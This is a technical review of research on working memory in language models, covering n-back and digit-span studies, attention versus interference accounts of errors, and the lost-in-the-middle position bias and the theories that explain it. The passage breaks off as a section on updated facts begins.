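### A model with room for four notes

Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do. Developers use language models to simulate students or customers when they train and test other AI systems, and a simulated student that never forgets a lesson is a poor guide to what real students will remember. Telling a model to behave like a person with limited memory had little effect on most models' digit spans. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still recalled all 20 digits, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B forgot too much, recalling only 4.34 on average.

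COMPACTOR is an agent that has to answer from a store with room for four entries, in line with Cowan's estimate of four chunks. A language model first reads the material and writes notes into the store, each under a short label such as "characters" or "theme". It can delete an entry or overwrite one by reusing its label, but once all four entries are in use, the program rejects any new label. The program then calls the model again with only the notes and the question, so the model cannot see anything it left out. A full COMPACTOR store keeps its old items unless the model deletes or overwrites them, whereas in a store that works by displacement, new items push out old ones.

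With this restriction, five of the nine models recalled between 7 and 9 digits, which is close to the human average. However, Claude Opus 4.6 recalled 20, GPT-5.4 and another Qwen3 model recalled 19, and Llama 3 8B recalled none. Fitting 20 digits into four entries requires an average of five per entry. The instructions had told the models to form chunks of one to three items and never to pack a long run into one entry, which would allow at most twelve digits. Limiting the number of entries therefore does little unless something also limits their size. Cowan faced the same difficulty with human chunks.

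The mistakes differed from people's even where the scores were similar. COMPACTOR often returned only the beginning of a list, such as 31034 for 31034131, as expected of a store that fills from the front. After one wrong digit, its next digit was also wrong 94.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for people and 56.1% for models that were only told to imitate limited memory. These models tended to give a list of the right length with one or two digits changed in the middle, which people seldom do.

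### The n-back task

Unlike copying a list, the n-back task requires a model to know how far back each item is. Suppose n is 2 and the letters are b, k, b, r, k, k.

| Place | Letter | Letter two places back | Correct answer | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | none | no match | |
| 2 | k | none | no match | |
| 3 | b | b | match | |
| 4 | r | k | no match | |
| 5 | k | b | no match | k stood three places back |
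| 6 | k | r | no match | k stood one place back |

The fifth and sixth letters are lures, which means each matches an earlier letter that is near, but not at, the distance being tested. Someone who calls the fifth letter a match remembers that there was a k but not its position. Lures cause many of the errors people make, and psychologists usually take these errors as a sign of interference, because the person clearly still remembers the letter.

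Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this task. In the version that Gong and colleagues used with ChatGPT, 8 of the 24 letters in a sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer d′ (d-prime), which measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches the participant calls a match, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches they call a match. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A participant with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. If the answers are unrelated to the letters, the two rates are equal and d′ is zero, however often the participant says "match".

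### From a human-like limit to a misunderstood task

In 2023 Gong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 50 sequences each of 1-, 2- and 3-back. Its d′ fell steeply, to about 1 at 3-back. They had defined the capacity limit as the point where d′ reaches 1, so they put the model's capacity at about three, which they also took to be the human limit. A different threshold would have given a different capacity. GPT-4 did far better, but the cost of using it kept them from testing beyond 3-back to find its limit.

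One of Gong and colleagues' results already suggested interference. In a spatial version of the task, the model had to remember the position of an X in a grid, and it did better when the grid was larger. In a larger grid, the X returns less often to a square it has just occupied, so fewer earlier positions resemble the current one. Gong and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it.

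Hu and Lewis (2024) interpreted the ChatGPT result differently in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* They had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, so its answer showed which letter it had retrieved. The eight models fell into three groups, and the four weakest models named the right letter at most 22% of the time at 2- and 3-back. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, consistently named the letter one place back, although its instructions and a worked example called for 2-back. Even when corrected after every short practice sequence, it could not get two answers right in a row. We would say that a person who made such errors had misunderstood the task.

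GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B scored in the middle, getting about half the letters right at 2-back. Hu and Lewis found that Gemma began with the correct task but drifted to 1-back about halfway through the sequence. They then planted 1-back answers in the record of its earlier responses. The more they planted, the more Gemma kept to 1-back, so its own earlier mistakes were evidently causing later ones.

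The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. At 10-back it was right 57% of the time, or 72% if the prompt first took it through the easier versions. Failure to keep to the task explains part of the decline in weaker models, but Llama clearly understood the task and still got worse as n grew. Hu and Lewis also had models write out the last n letters before each answer. This greatly improved the models' accuracy, but it changes the task, because people have no time to recite the letters between items.

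### Imprecise attention or interference

Suppose a model understands 2-back and still calls the fifth letter in the example a match. On the precision account, this happens because attention cannot single out the item two places back. The neighbouring items get scores almost as high, so part of the weight goes to the k three places back, and the model reads the wrong letter. Only a few near neighbours compete for attention here, unlike in a very long text, where attention is diluted across many items.

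Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, found support for the precision account in transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained only on the n-back task. As n grew, attention spread over more positions and accuracy fell. The models were more accurate at a given letter when they put more attention weight on the item n places back. But most of the larger variants, with a second layer or more heads, were more than 95% accurate, so the finding might apply only to the smallest transformers.

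According to the interference account, attention finds the right item, but the model's internal vectors mix its content with that of other recent items, which makes the model's decision less accurate. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found this mixing in a range of pretrained models. Performance fell as the models had to keep track of more items, and their errors were biased towards recent items. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content inside the models. *Unable to Forget*, a study of facts that change repeatedly within the context window, likewise found that retrieval accuracy fell steadily as interference increased.

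Both accounts predict errors on lures, so counting errors cannot distinguish them, but they differ on what should happen inside the model. If imprecise attention causes the errors, the model should attend to the wrong item when it errs, and sharpening its attention should help. If interference causes them, the model should attend to the right item even when it errs, and removing the content of the competing items should help more than sharpening attention.

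### A test inside fifteen models

In October 2026 Gong, who had led the ChatGPT study and proposed the precision account with Zhang, tested these predictions on 15 models from three families. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each prompt gave three solved sequences and then a new one, and showed the correct answers to all earlier letters so that a model's mistakes could not affect its later answers. Models drifted to an easier task in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and n, all involving small models at 4-back or beyond.

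The models still got worse as n grew. Their median d′ was 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, they wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of the lures at neighbouring distances, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Gong then looked for the attention heads that most affect the model's answer. He ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the letter n places back, so that one was a match and the other was not. He copied the output of a single head from the first run into the second and measured how far the model's answer moved towards its answer in the first run. In most models, one head had a much larger effect than the rest. At 2-back, it accounted for between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs' answers.

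When a model missed a true match, the attention of its five most important heads was usually on the right letter. The median share of misses in which it was not, across models, was only 16% at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. In most of the remaining misses, the heads attended to the right letter but their output already favored the wrong answer. In the others, their output favored the right answer, but the model lost it in later layers. The precision account does not predict either kind of failure.

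The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception, with attention off target in 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. One possible reason is that larger models spread the task over more heads, so the five that Gong examined are weaker evidence of what the whole model is doing. Whatever the reason, the finding that models attend to the right letter and still miss the match is much better supported for small models than for the largest one.

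In 91% to 96% of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring item got more attention than the target. These heads respond mainly to the identity of the letter. When the current letter is k, they attend to an earlier k, which on a lure trial is at the wrong distance. A correct answer also depends on the distance. The result therefore does not clearly support the precision account, although it seems to match what that account predicts.

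Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream at the current letter, to tell matches from lures. The probe and the models' own preference for "match" were both scored by the chance that a randomly chosen match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. At 2-back, the models' preference scored a median of 0.63 and the probe, at its best layer, scored 1.00. At 3-back, the figures were 0.58 and 0.98. The probe also correctly classified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches at 2-back. A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, and that seems to be what happened here. The models encoded the position of the matching letter, but this information barely affected their answers.

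### Sharper attention and fewer distractors

Gong next changed the models' internals and measured the effect on d′. To sharpen attention, he multiplied the scores of the three most important heads by 1.5 before the softmax. In the nurse's chart example, this would raise the weight on the four o'clock reading from 0.64 to 0.78. To remove distractors, he found the directions in the residual stream that encode an item's letter, and at every layer he halved the component along those directions for every earlier item except the target. The table gives the median change in d′ across the 15 models at 2-, 3- and 4-back, excluding two cases with near-chance scores. The last row covers only 2- and 3-back and excludes the largest model.

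| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter identity of all items except the target | +0.60 |
| Apply the same change to randomly chosen directions | −0.03 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Remove the target's letter identity instead | −1.54 |

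Halving the distractors' letter identity helped in 42 of 43 cases. In the cases where Gong reported hits and false alarms separately, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the median hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. Calculated from these medians, d′ rises from about 1.6 to about 2.3.

Gong explains the difference with a simple model of the decision. Let S be how far the target alone separates matches from non-matches, and β the shift that the distractors add, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. Let D be the variance that the distractors cause and Z the variance from everything else. If we remove a fraction α of the distractors' content, then

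d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²D + Z)

If S = 3, β = −1 and D = Z = 1, d′ is 2/√2, or 1.41, with nothing removed. Removing half of the distractors' content raises it to 2.24. But many heads in many layers add distractor content, and sharpening a few of them affects only their own share. If that share is a tenth, even perfect sharpening raises d′ only to 1.56. The formula also predicts that complete removal should help most, but in the experiment it gave a smaller median gain (0.46) than removing half.

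These interventions do not cleanly separate the two accounts. Halving a lure's letter identity weakens the lure, so a model with imprecise attention should also raise fewer false alarms. The gain of 0.60 therefore shows that the competing letters cause the poor performance, which both accounts accept. Sharpening is also an imperfect test, because it may make a head that responds to letter identity concentrate even more on the lure. The stronger evidence for interference is that misses occurred with attention on the right letter and that the probe succeeded. Gong also sharpened or flattened all the heads at once, and a slight flattening worked best in 19 of 30 cases, while sharpening worked best in only 2. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models' attention is too blurred.

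The method can't be used to improve a model in practice, because to spare the target letter, the experimenter has to know which one it is.

### Why two layers are enough

The transformer design does not force a model to fail at n-back. Xiong and colleagues and Gong both trained transformers with just two layers that solve the task. These models can solve it because of how a transformer can compare two letters.

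A single attention layer that gives fixed weights to the current letter and the letter n places back cannot reliably tell matches from mismatches. Its score is the sum of a number f that depends on the current letter and a number g that depends on the earlier one. The matching pairs b–b and k–k score f(b) + g(b) and f(k) + g(k), while the mismatched pairs b–k and k–b score f(b) + g(k) and f(k) + g(b). The two matches have the same combined score as the two mismatches, so they cannot both score higher than the mismatches. Gong confirmed this by fixing the attention of 720 trained one-layer models on exactly the right two letters, which reduced their d′ to within 0.07 of zero, or close to chance. A one-layer model of this kind can therefore detect a match only through changes in its attention weights.

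A two-layer model can do the task in two steps. A head in the first layer uses the position code to attend to the item n places back, whatever letter it is, and copies that letter into the residual stream at the current position. The vector there then holds both letters, so the second layer can compare them directly, without competition from the other letters. In Gong's two-layer models with a learned position code, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 from 1-back to 6-back, with no steady decline. Models with a position code that only favours nearer tokens failed at every n, with a d′ between 1.3 and 1.8, because such a code cannot pick out an item two or more places back.

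The pretrained models had between 6 and 48 layers, which is enough to do the same. The limit must come from what they learned in training, as with the narrow bandwidth that Schnabel and colleagues found. Noticing that a word has occurred before often helps a model predict ordinary text, but it rarely matters whether the word occurred exactly three lines ago. This may be why the important heads respond so strongly to a letter's identity and why its distance has so little effect on the decision.

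### How far the n-back results reach

Gong's evidence comes from one family of tasks using artificial letter sequences, and from models of up to 14 billion parameters. Among these models, removing distractors helped larger ones more. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's d′ at 2-back with the distractors left in. Whether the trend continues in much larger models is unknown.

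The most capable models now make few errors on the easy versions of the n-back test. Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy across 1-, 2- and 3-back of 97.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 93.1% for GPT-5.4 and 86.6% for people. Even Qwen3 8B, a small model, reached 99.6%. These results rule out a general limit of about three items, but they are weak evidence about interference, because Wang and colleagues did not report errors on lures separately or test beyond 3-back.

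Some of the other scores show that a test of this kind can easily measure something besides memory. One Qwen3 30B model scored zero, although guessing between "same" and "different" would have got many answers right. The same model scored 84.8% as part of COMPACTOR, which gave it less information. Unlike a lack of memory, a failure to follow the instructions or the answer format would explain both scores. A more basic objection is that a test does not measure memory at all if the model can look back at every letter.

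### Tests of control

People with larger working memories tend to have better control, such as being able to ignore distractions or switch to a new rule. If models have ample storage but trouble using the right item, they might do badly on tests of control despite their very long digit spans. De Langis and colleagues gave models two such tests.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the participant must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults sort about 77% correctly. Given similar instructions, five of the six text-only models scored between 30% and 32%, and Gemma 2 9B scored 12%. Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give 33%. Hints about strategy raised the best score to 52%. People's most typical mistake is to stick with the old rule after it has changed, but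 the models seldom did this because they had hardly settled on a rule. Their accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. Like n-back, this task lasts many turns and requires the participant to keep track of what currently applies.

The other test was the flanker task, in which the participant responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, the models were right 40% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50% and people reach about 95%. De Langis and colleagues see this as weak control of attention. However, a person can see which letter is in the middle, while a model has to work it out from a row of tokens. The models did much better when all the letters called for the same response, but then any letter gives the right answer. The models may therefore have failed to find the middle letter, rather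 than failed to ignore the others.

Results from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, fit this explanation. On strings with conflicting letters, reasoning raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 47% to 91%, and that of a Qwen model with 32 billion from 64% to 98.5%. The models used hundreds of tokens or more for a task that takes people half a second. Writing out the string makes it easier to count to the middle. Reasoning helped little with card sorting. The reasoning version of Llama did no better than the ordinary one, Qwen3 8B reached 53% at best, and the models' written reasoning often included made-up cards or did not finish within 30,000 tokens.

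## Why the beginning and end of the window count most

When people hear a list of words and recall them in any order, they remember the first few and the last few best. Psychologists call these the primacy effect and the recency effect. Plotting recall against position gives a U-shaped curve, known as the serial-position curve. Language models often produce a similar curve when an experimenter moves a fact to different places in the context window.

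The usual explanation of the human curve involves two memory stores, one short-term and one long-term. People can rehearse the first words many times before the list gets long, so those words are more likely to reach long-term memory. The last words are still in the short-term store when recall begins. Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz supported this account in 1966 by having people count aloud for up to 30 seconds between hearing the list and recalling it. The counting removed the recency effect but left the primacy effect.

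A transformer doesn't rehearse, and it keeps its first and last tokens in the same key-value cache, so neither half of this explanation applies to it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lost in the Middle* that attention can in principle retrieve any token in the window equally well, so any preference models show for certain positions must have another cause.

### One answer among twenty passages

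Liu and colleagues gave a model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a set of short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage in each set contained the answer, and a search program chose the others for their relevance to the question. They moved the passage with the answer to different places in the set and measured how often the model answered correctly. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages and with none.

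| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the passage containing the answer was in tenth place than when it was given no passages at all. Given only the right passage, it scored 88.3%. The multi-passage prompts were only about 3,000 tokens long, so accuracy can drop in the middle even when the text isn't especially long.

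The U-shaped curve, in which accuracy is highest for information at the beginning and end of the window, comes mostly from GPT-3.5-Turbo. LongChat has a strong primacy effect and hardly any recency effect, while the accuracy of Claude and MPT varies by less than five points across all positions. The pattern also depends on model size. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the one with 7 billion parameters was more accurate only on late passages, while those with 13 and 70 billion were more accurate on passages at both ends.

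In a second task, the model had to find a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs of strings and return its partner. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared. The long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position, but it got every answer right when the prompt gave the wanted string before the list as well as after it. This could help because the causal mask lets each position use only earlier text, so the vector at the matching pair can record the match only if the request comes first. Giving the question before the Wikipedia passages as well as after them did little to improve accuracy, perhaps because exact matching is easier to do in advance than judging relevance.

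### Where the curve persists and where it vanishes

Open models still showed the curve in late 2026. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports it in six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on questions accompanied by 10 to 30 documents. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tested Hunyuan-A13B by hiding a sentence at different depths in texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model assigned an especially low probability to the correct answer when the sentence lay 30% to 80% of the way through. Further training on long texts substantially reduced the problem.

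The shape of the accuracy curve also depends on how full the window is. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the U fades once the input takes up more than half the window, as primacy weakens and recency grows. Accuracy then depends mostly on how close the relevant text is to the end. The same model could therefore show a U with shorter inputs and a simple preference for late text with longer ones.

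The average scores of the most capable models limit how far their accuracy can fall in the middle of the window. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the MRCR test with inputs of half a million to a million tokens. If the requested items were spread evenly and all the lost points fell in the middle third, its score there would be about 89%. By comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost over 20 points when the answer moved from the first to the tenth of 20 short passages.

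The curve can also disappear because a task is too easy. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models lists of 12 words, then asked whether particular words had been on them. All three models recognised the studied words perfectly at every position. People given lists of this kind recall words from the beginning and end better than those in positions 4 to 8.

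This is weak evidence that models lack a position effect, because a perfect score leaves no room for one to appear. The human figures also come from recall tests, where people have to produce the words, while the models only had to recognise them. The human curve is usually flatter in recognition tests.

### Position codes that favour nearby text

Some position codes build a preference for recent text directly into attention. ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. If the current position is t and the earlier token is at position j, the new score is

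sⱼ − m(t − j)

where m is a fixed slope. Softmax raises e to the power of the score, so the penalty multiplies the token's weight by e^(−m(t − j)) relative to a token with an equal match at the current position. With a slope of 1/256, the effect is as follows.

| Tokens back | Penalty | Weight relative to an equal match here |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 11.7 | 0.000008 |

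Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, call such a penalty a decay mask. MPT-30B-Instruct uses one, ALiBi. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, it did slightly better with the answer in first place, nearly 3,000 tokens back, than with the answer in the middle, even though a decay mask might be expected to make performance fall steadily with distance from the question.

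Researchers disagree about whether the rotary codes used in most current models also bias attention toward nearby text. The inventors of the rotary code argued that they do, and *Beyond Real* (2025) repeats the claim that attention between any query and key falls with distance on average. *ID-Align* (2025) describes the original demonstration, which plotted the score for a query and a key made entirely of ones. At distance zero, every pair of numbers in that query lines up with its partner in the key, so the score starts at its maximum and rotation can only lower it.

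In a trained model, a query and a key can point in different directions before they are rotated. If a pair of numbers turns by a hundredth of a degree per token, and training has set the key 10 degrees away from the query, the rotation closes this gap at a distance of 1,000 tokens. The pair then adds the most to the score at that distance, and less for nearer tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that for any query and any distance, some key gets the most weight at exactly that distance. It also proves that if the queries and keys are drawn at random from a bell curve, the expected score is the same at every distance.

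Wu and colleagues derive a decay from rotary codes, but only by assuming that the model relies on the slowest-turning pairs and that queries and keys start out nearly aligned. Even then, a pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token loses only about 0.5% of its contribution over 1,000 tokens, because the cosine of 0.1 is 0.995. Rotary codes therefore allow a model to learn to favour nearby text, or text at some other distance, but don't force it to do either.

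### Training text that rewards recency

Nearby words usually help a model predict the next word more than distant ones do. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, argues that models learn the recency effect from this property of text. He gave GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by unrelated text and an unfinished sentence about one of the people. With 20 facts, the model was more accurate on those near the beginning and end of the list than on those in the middle.

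Janik then repeated the experiment with the Pythia models, which come in many sizes and share a rotary position code. All of them showed primacy, but the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no recency. If the position code produced the recency effect by itself, the smallest model should have had it too. Janik concludes that people structure their writing in ways that suit their own memory, and that models learn the pattern from it. His experiments are stronger evidence that recency is learned than that it comes from the way people write, because he didn't vary the training text.

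Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, varied which words a model had to recall. They trained two GPT-2 models and a version of Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one condition, which psychologists call free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In another, called running span, it had to reproduce only the last n words, with n chosen at random from 1 to 7. The last word was therefore needed every time, and the seventh from last only about one time in seven.

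Models trained on free recall alone had near-perfect accuracy and a strong tendency to start with the first word. Those trained on running span alone showed a recency effect that followed how often the task had required each position. When the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together, their accuracy in free recall became U-shaped, highest at the beginning and end of the list. Llama still recalled almost everything, but it now started from either end of the list. The results were similar when the models filled in missing symbols in a sequence, a task closer to ordinary language-model training.

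Some psychologists explain the human curve in much the same way. Salvatore and colleagues cite work showing that human forgetting follows statistical patterns in news articles, emails and social media posts. On this view, people remember recent items better because they are more likely to need those items again. Other work finds that favouring the start of the list is the best strategy for tasks where every item matters equally.

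### Routes through the layers

The causal mask favours early text because early tokens can reach the output by more routes. Suppose a text has four tokens and each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the fourth token has drawn a quarter of its content from each position. In the next layer it again takes a quarter from each, but the vectors at the second and third positions now contain some of the first token's content. The first token's share is therefore

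¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52

The fourth token can contribute only through its own position, since no earlier position can attend to it. Its share is ¼ × ¼, or about 0.06. The bottom row of the table adds the residual stream, which passes each position's vector to the next layer, and weights it equally with attention.

| Share of the content at the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
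|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers of attention | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers with the residual stream | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The values in the bottom row form a small U, even with no position code and no training. Chowdhury (2026) bases a theory on this in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is close to even.

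However, residual connections raise only the last token's share. The third token's share remains below the second's. The same is true in longer texts, because every term in Chowdhury's formula is flat or falls towards the end, apart from a spike at the last position. In the prompts used by Liu and colleagues, the last tokens belong to the question, so residual connections and the mask alone would give the twentieth passage no advantage over the tenth. The twentieth passage would have an advantage only if attention also favoured nearby tokens, because of either the position code or training.

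Multiple routes also help explain how a model with a distance penalty can use text far away. Information can travel x tokens in several short hops, one in each layer. The hops add up to x, so every route pays the same total penalty, but the number of routes grows with distance. In a model with t + 1 layers of attention and no residual stream, Wu and colleagues show that a token's total influence is proportional to

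C(x + t, t) × e^(−mx)

where C(x + t, t) counts the ways to divide x into t + 1 hops, some of which may be zero. With three layers there are 3 routes across one token and 66 across ten. Influence is greatest at a distance of t / (e^m − 1). For 32 layers, that is about 48 tokens back with a slope of ½, and about 7,900 tokens back with a slope of 1/256. In a text shorter than that, the gentler slope leaves the first token with the most influence, despite having the largest penalty.

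### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token or first few tokens, whatever these happen to be. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, and every later position can see the first token. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing softmax with a function that can return zero reduced the effect. (Some programs that cut down the cache keep the sink tokens for this reason.)

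Wu and colleagues explain sinks by the routes described above. Even if each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, the first token of the text can influence every later position indirectly, while the first token in each token's limited view has no such role. This explanation predicts that sinks form at the first token of the text and not at the start of each view, as other researchers had already found.

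A sink doesn't necessarily help the model use the text near the beginning, since a model can attend heavily to an opening marker without using the first document. Salvatore and colleagues tested for a connection by randomly blanking out parts of the layers that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention. In free recall, accuracy fell across the list, most of all at the first word. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shaped curve, while performance on running span hardly changed. Blanking out a layer also removes whatever else it does, so the loss of the sink may not be the only cause. But disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses, which suggests that the first token has a special role in recalling the list as a whole.

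### Four theories of the curve

All the main theories agree that the causal mask contributes to primacy. They disagree over recency and over how much training matters.

| Theory | What produces recency | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Position codes, and training data that favours late items | Proofs, and small networks made almost entirely of attention |
| Herasimchyk and colleagues | Residual connections and position codes | Influence of each token in ten trained models |
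| Chowdhury | Residual connections | Influence of each token in untrained models |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Tasks that mostly need recent items | Models trained from scratch on memory tasks |

Wu and colleagues prove that in a network of attention layers without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't collapse this way, and why they don't is left as an open problem. In the paper's experiments, small networks had to find the right item among eight. When the right item appeared equally often at every position in training, the networks favoured the first item, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last items.

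*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) puts the residual stream back into the analysis. At each layer, a position keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its own content and takes a fraction λ from attention. With infinitely many layers, the collapse happens if the sum of the λ values is infinite and doesn't happen if the sum is finite. A real model has a few dozen layers, so neither result settles what it will do, and the comparison with actual models matters more.

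For that comparison, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in trained models and predicted each token's influence on the output. They measured the actual influence by how much the probability of the predicted next token responds to a tiny change in each input token. Chowdhury reports that predictions from an early version of the theory had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 with the measured profiles. The revised version gives the error as how far the predicted influence would have to move to match the measurements, as a fraction of the text's length. This error averaged 0.09 over 30 combinations of model and text collection, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. When the researchers changed the strength of attention in six models, primacy and recency shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

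This is good evidence that residual connections matter, but it doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Chowdhury objects that λ comes from trained models. For models with rotary codes, the prediction also uses the average behaviour of their trained attention. The ALiBi predictions depend less on training because they leave out everything attention has learned about content, and for MPT-30B the distance was only 0.02.

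Chowdhury avoids the problem by measuring models before training. In an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2, the influence of 2,048 tokens formed a lopsided U that matched the formula with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary code made almost no difference. The curve remained after training, which Chowdhury takes to mean that ordinary training doesn't overcome the architecture.

The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training and about 1,000 times afterwards. If training had only failed to remove the valley in the middle, this ratio should have stayed about the same. Chowdhury suggests that the model learns to use middle positions more slowly because they receive a weaker training signal. The valley would also deepen if attention to the two ends helped the model predict its training text.

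The experiments by Salvatore and colleagues count against a purely architectural explanation. Their GPT-2 models had the same mask and residual connections in every condition, but accuracy formed a U only when the tasks made both recent and distant items useful. The smallest Pythia's lack of recency and the smallest Llama 2's lack of primacy are also hard to explain by the features they share with larger models of the same design. A purely data-based explanation fails too, because T5, which processes its input in both directions, showed no primacy after training on the same free-recall task.

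The clearest way to separate the theories is to keep the architecture fixed and change where useful information appears in the training data. *Make Position Uninformative* comes close to this test, reporting four controlled changes to the training data that each moved the curve in the predicted direction. Training a small set of added weights also flattened the curve in existing models. With 20 and 30 documents, accuracy at the worst position was significantly better than with a rival method, although average accuracy was not. The architecture may well put the middle at a disadvantage at the start, but training can apparently overcome it, since training so few weights was enough to flatten the curve.

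The link between influence and accuracy also needs testing. A token can have little influence on average and still determine the answer to a particular question. Herasimchyk and colleagues and Chowdhury don't claim that their influence curves explain failures to retrieve text. One could adjust the strength of attention in a trained model, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, and also measure retrieval accuracy at each position. If the influence curve changed but the accuracy curve didn't, these theories would explain something real about transformers but not why models miss the tenth passage.

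### Whether distance causes decay

Papers on position codes often describe the preference for nearby text as decay. In human memory, decay means that the memory itself fades. A distance penalty, however, leaves the key and value of the nurse's morning reading of 150 unchanged and only lowers the reading's attention score when the model processes a later token.

A strong enough match can therefore make up for the distance. Suppose the 150 lies 1,000 tokens back, and its score before the penalty is 10 higher than that of a competing reading at the current position. With a slope of 1/256, the penalty reduces the lead to about 6.1, so the old reading still gets about 440 times as much weight. The two are equal only at a distance of 2,560 tokens. At 100,000 tokens the penalty is about 390, which no realistic match could overcome, and that head can no longer reach the reading directly. A head with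 a gentler slope might still do so, or other tokens might pass the information along. (A model that replaces the cache with a fixed-size memory may favour recent text for a different reason, because new content overwrites old.)

Performance doesn't simply decay with distance either. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with the answer in the first of 20 passages, the one farthest from the question. In the lookup task, stating the wanted string at the start removed the errors, even though each pair was still the same distance from the end. The best support for the term "decay" comes from Du and colleagues, who hid the filler from the model and found that distance alone can reduce accuracy. The term fairly describes that drop, but the evidence remained in the cache.

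Janik tested decay and interference separately in GPT-J by changing what came between the list of facts and the question. He used repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" as meaningless filler. Accuracy rose until about ten repetitions, then slowly declined. Ten new facts lowered accuracy much more than filler of similar length, especially when they were about the same people as the original list. For example, adding facts such as Paul's job made it harder for the model to retrieve the fact that he had a guitar, even though the facts didn't conflict. Adding similar facts also removed the recency effect, so facts near the end of the original list no longer had an advantage.

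## What happens when a fact in the window is updated

The facts that Janik added did not contradict his original list, but in practice later text often contradicts earlier text, as when a customer changes a delivery address or a nurse takes a new reading. The replaced statement, called a superseded value, stays in the window. Its entries stay in the key-value cache too, so the model has to select between the old and new versions every time it answers.

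### A short stream of updates

Suppose a chart has six entries in this order: pressure 150, pulse 88, pressure 135, pulse 92, pulse 79, pressure 120. Researchers call such entries key-value pairs. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention, so "label" is a safer word than "key".

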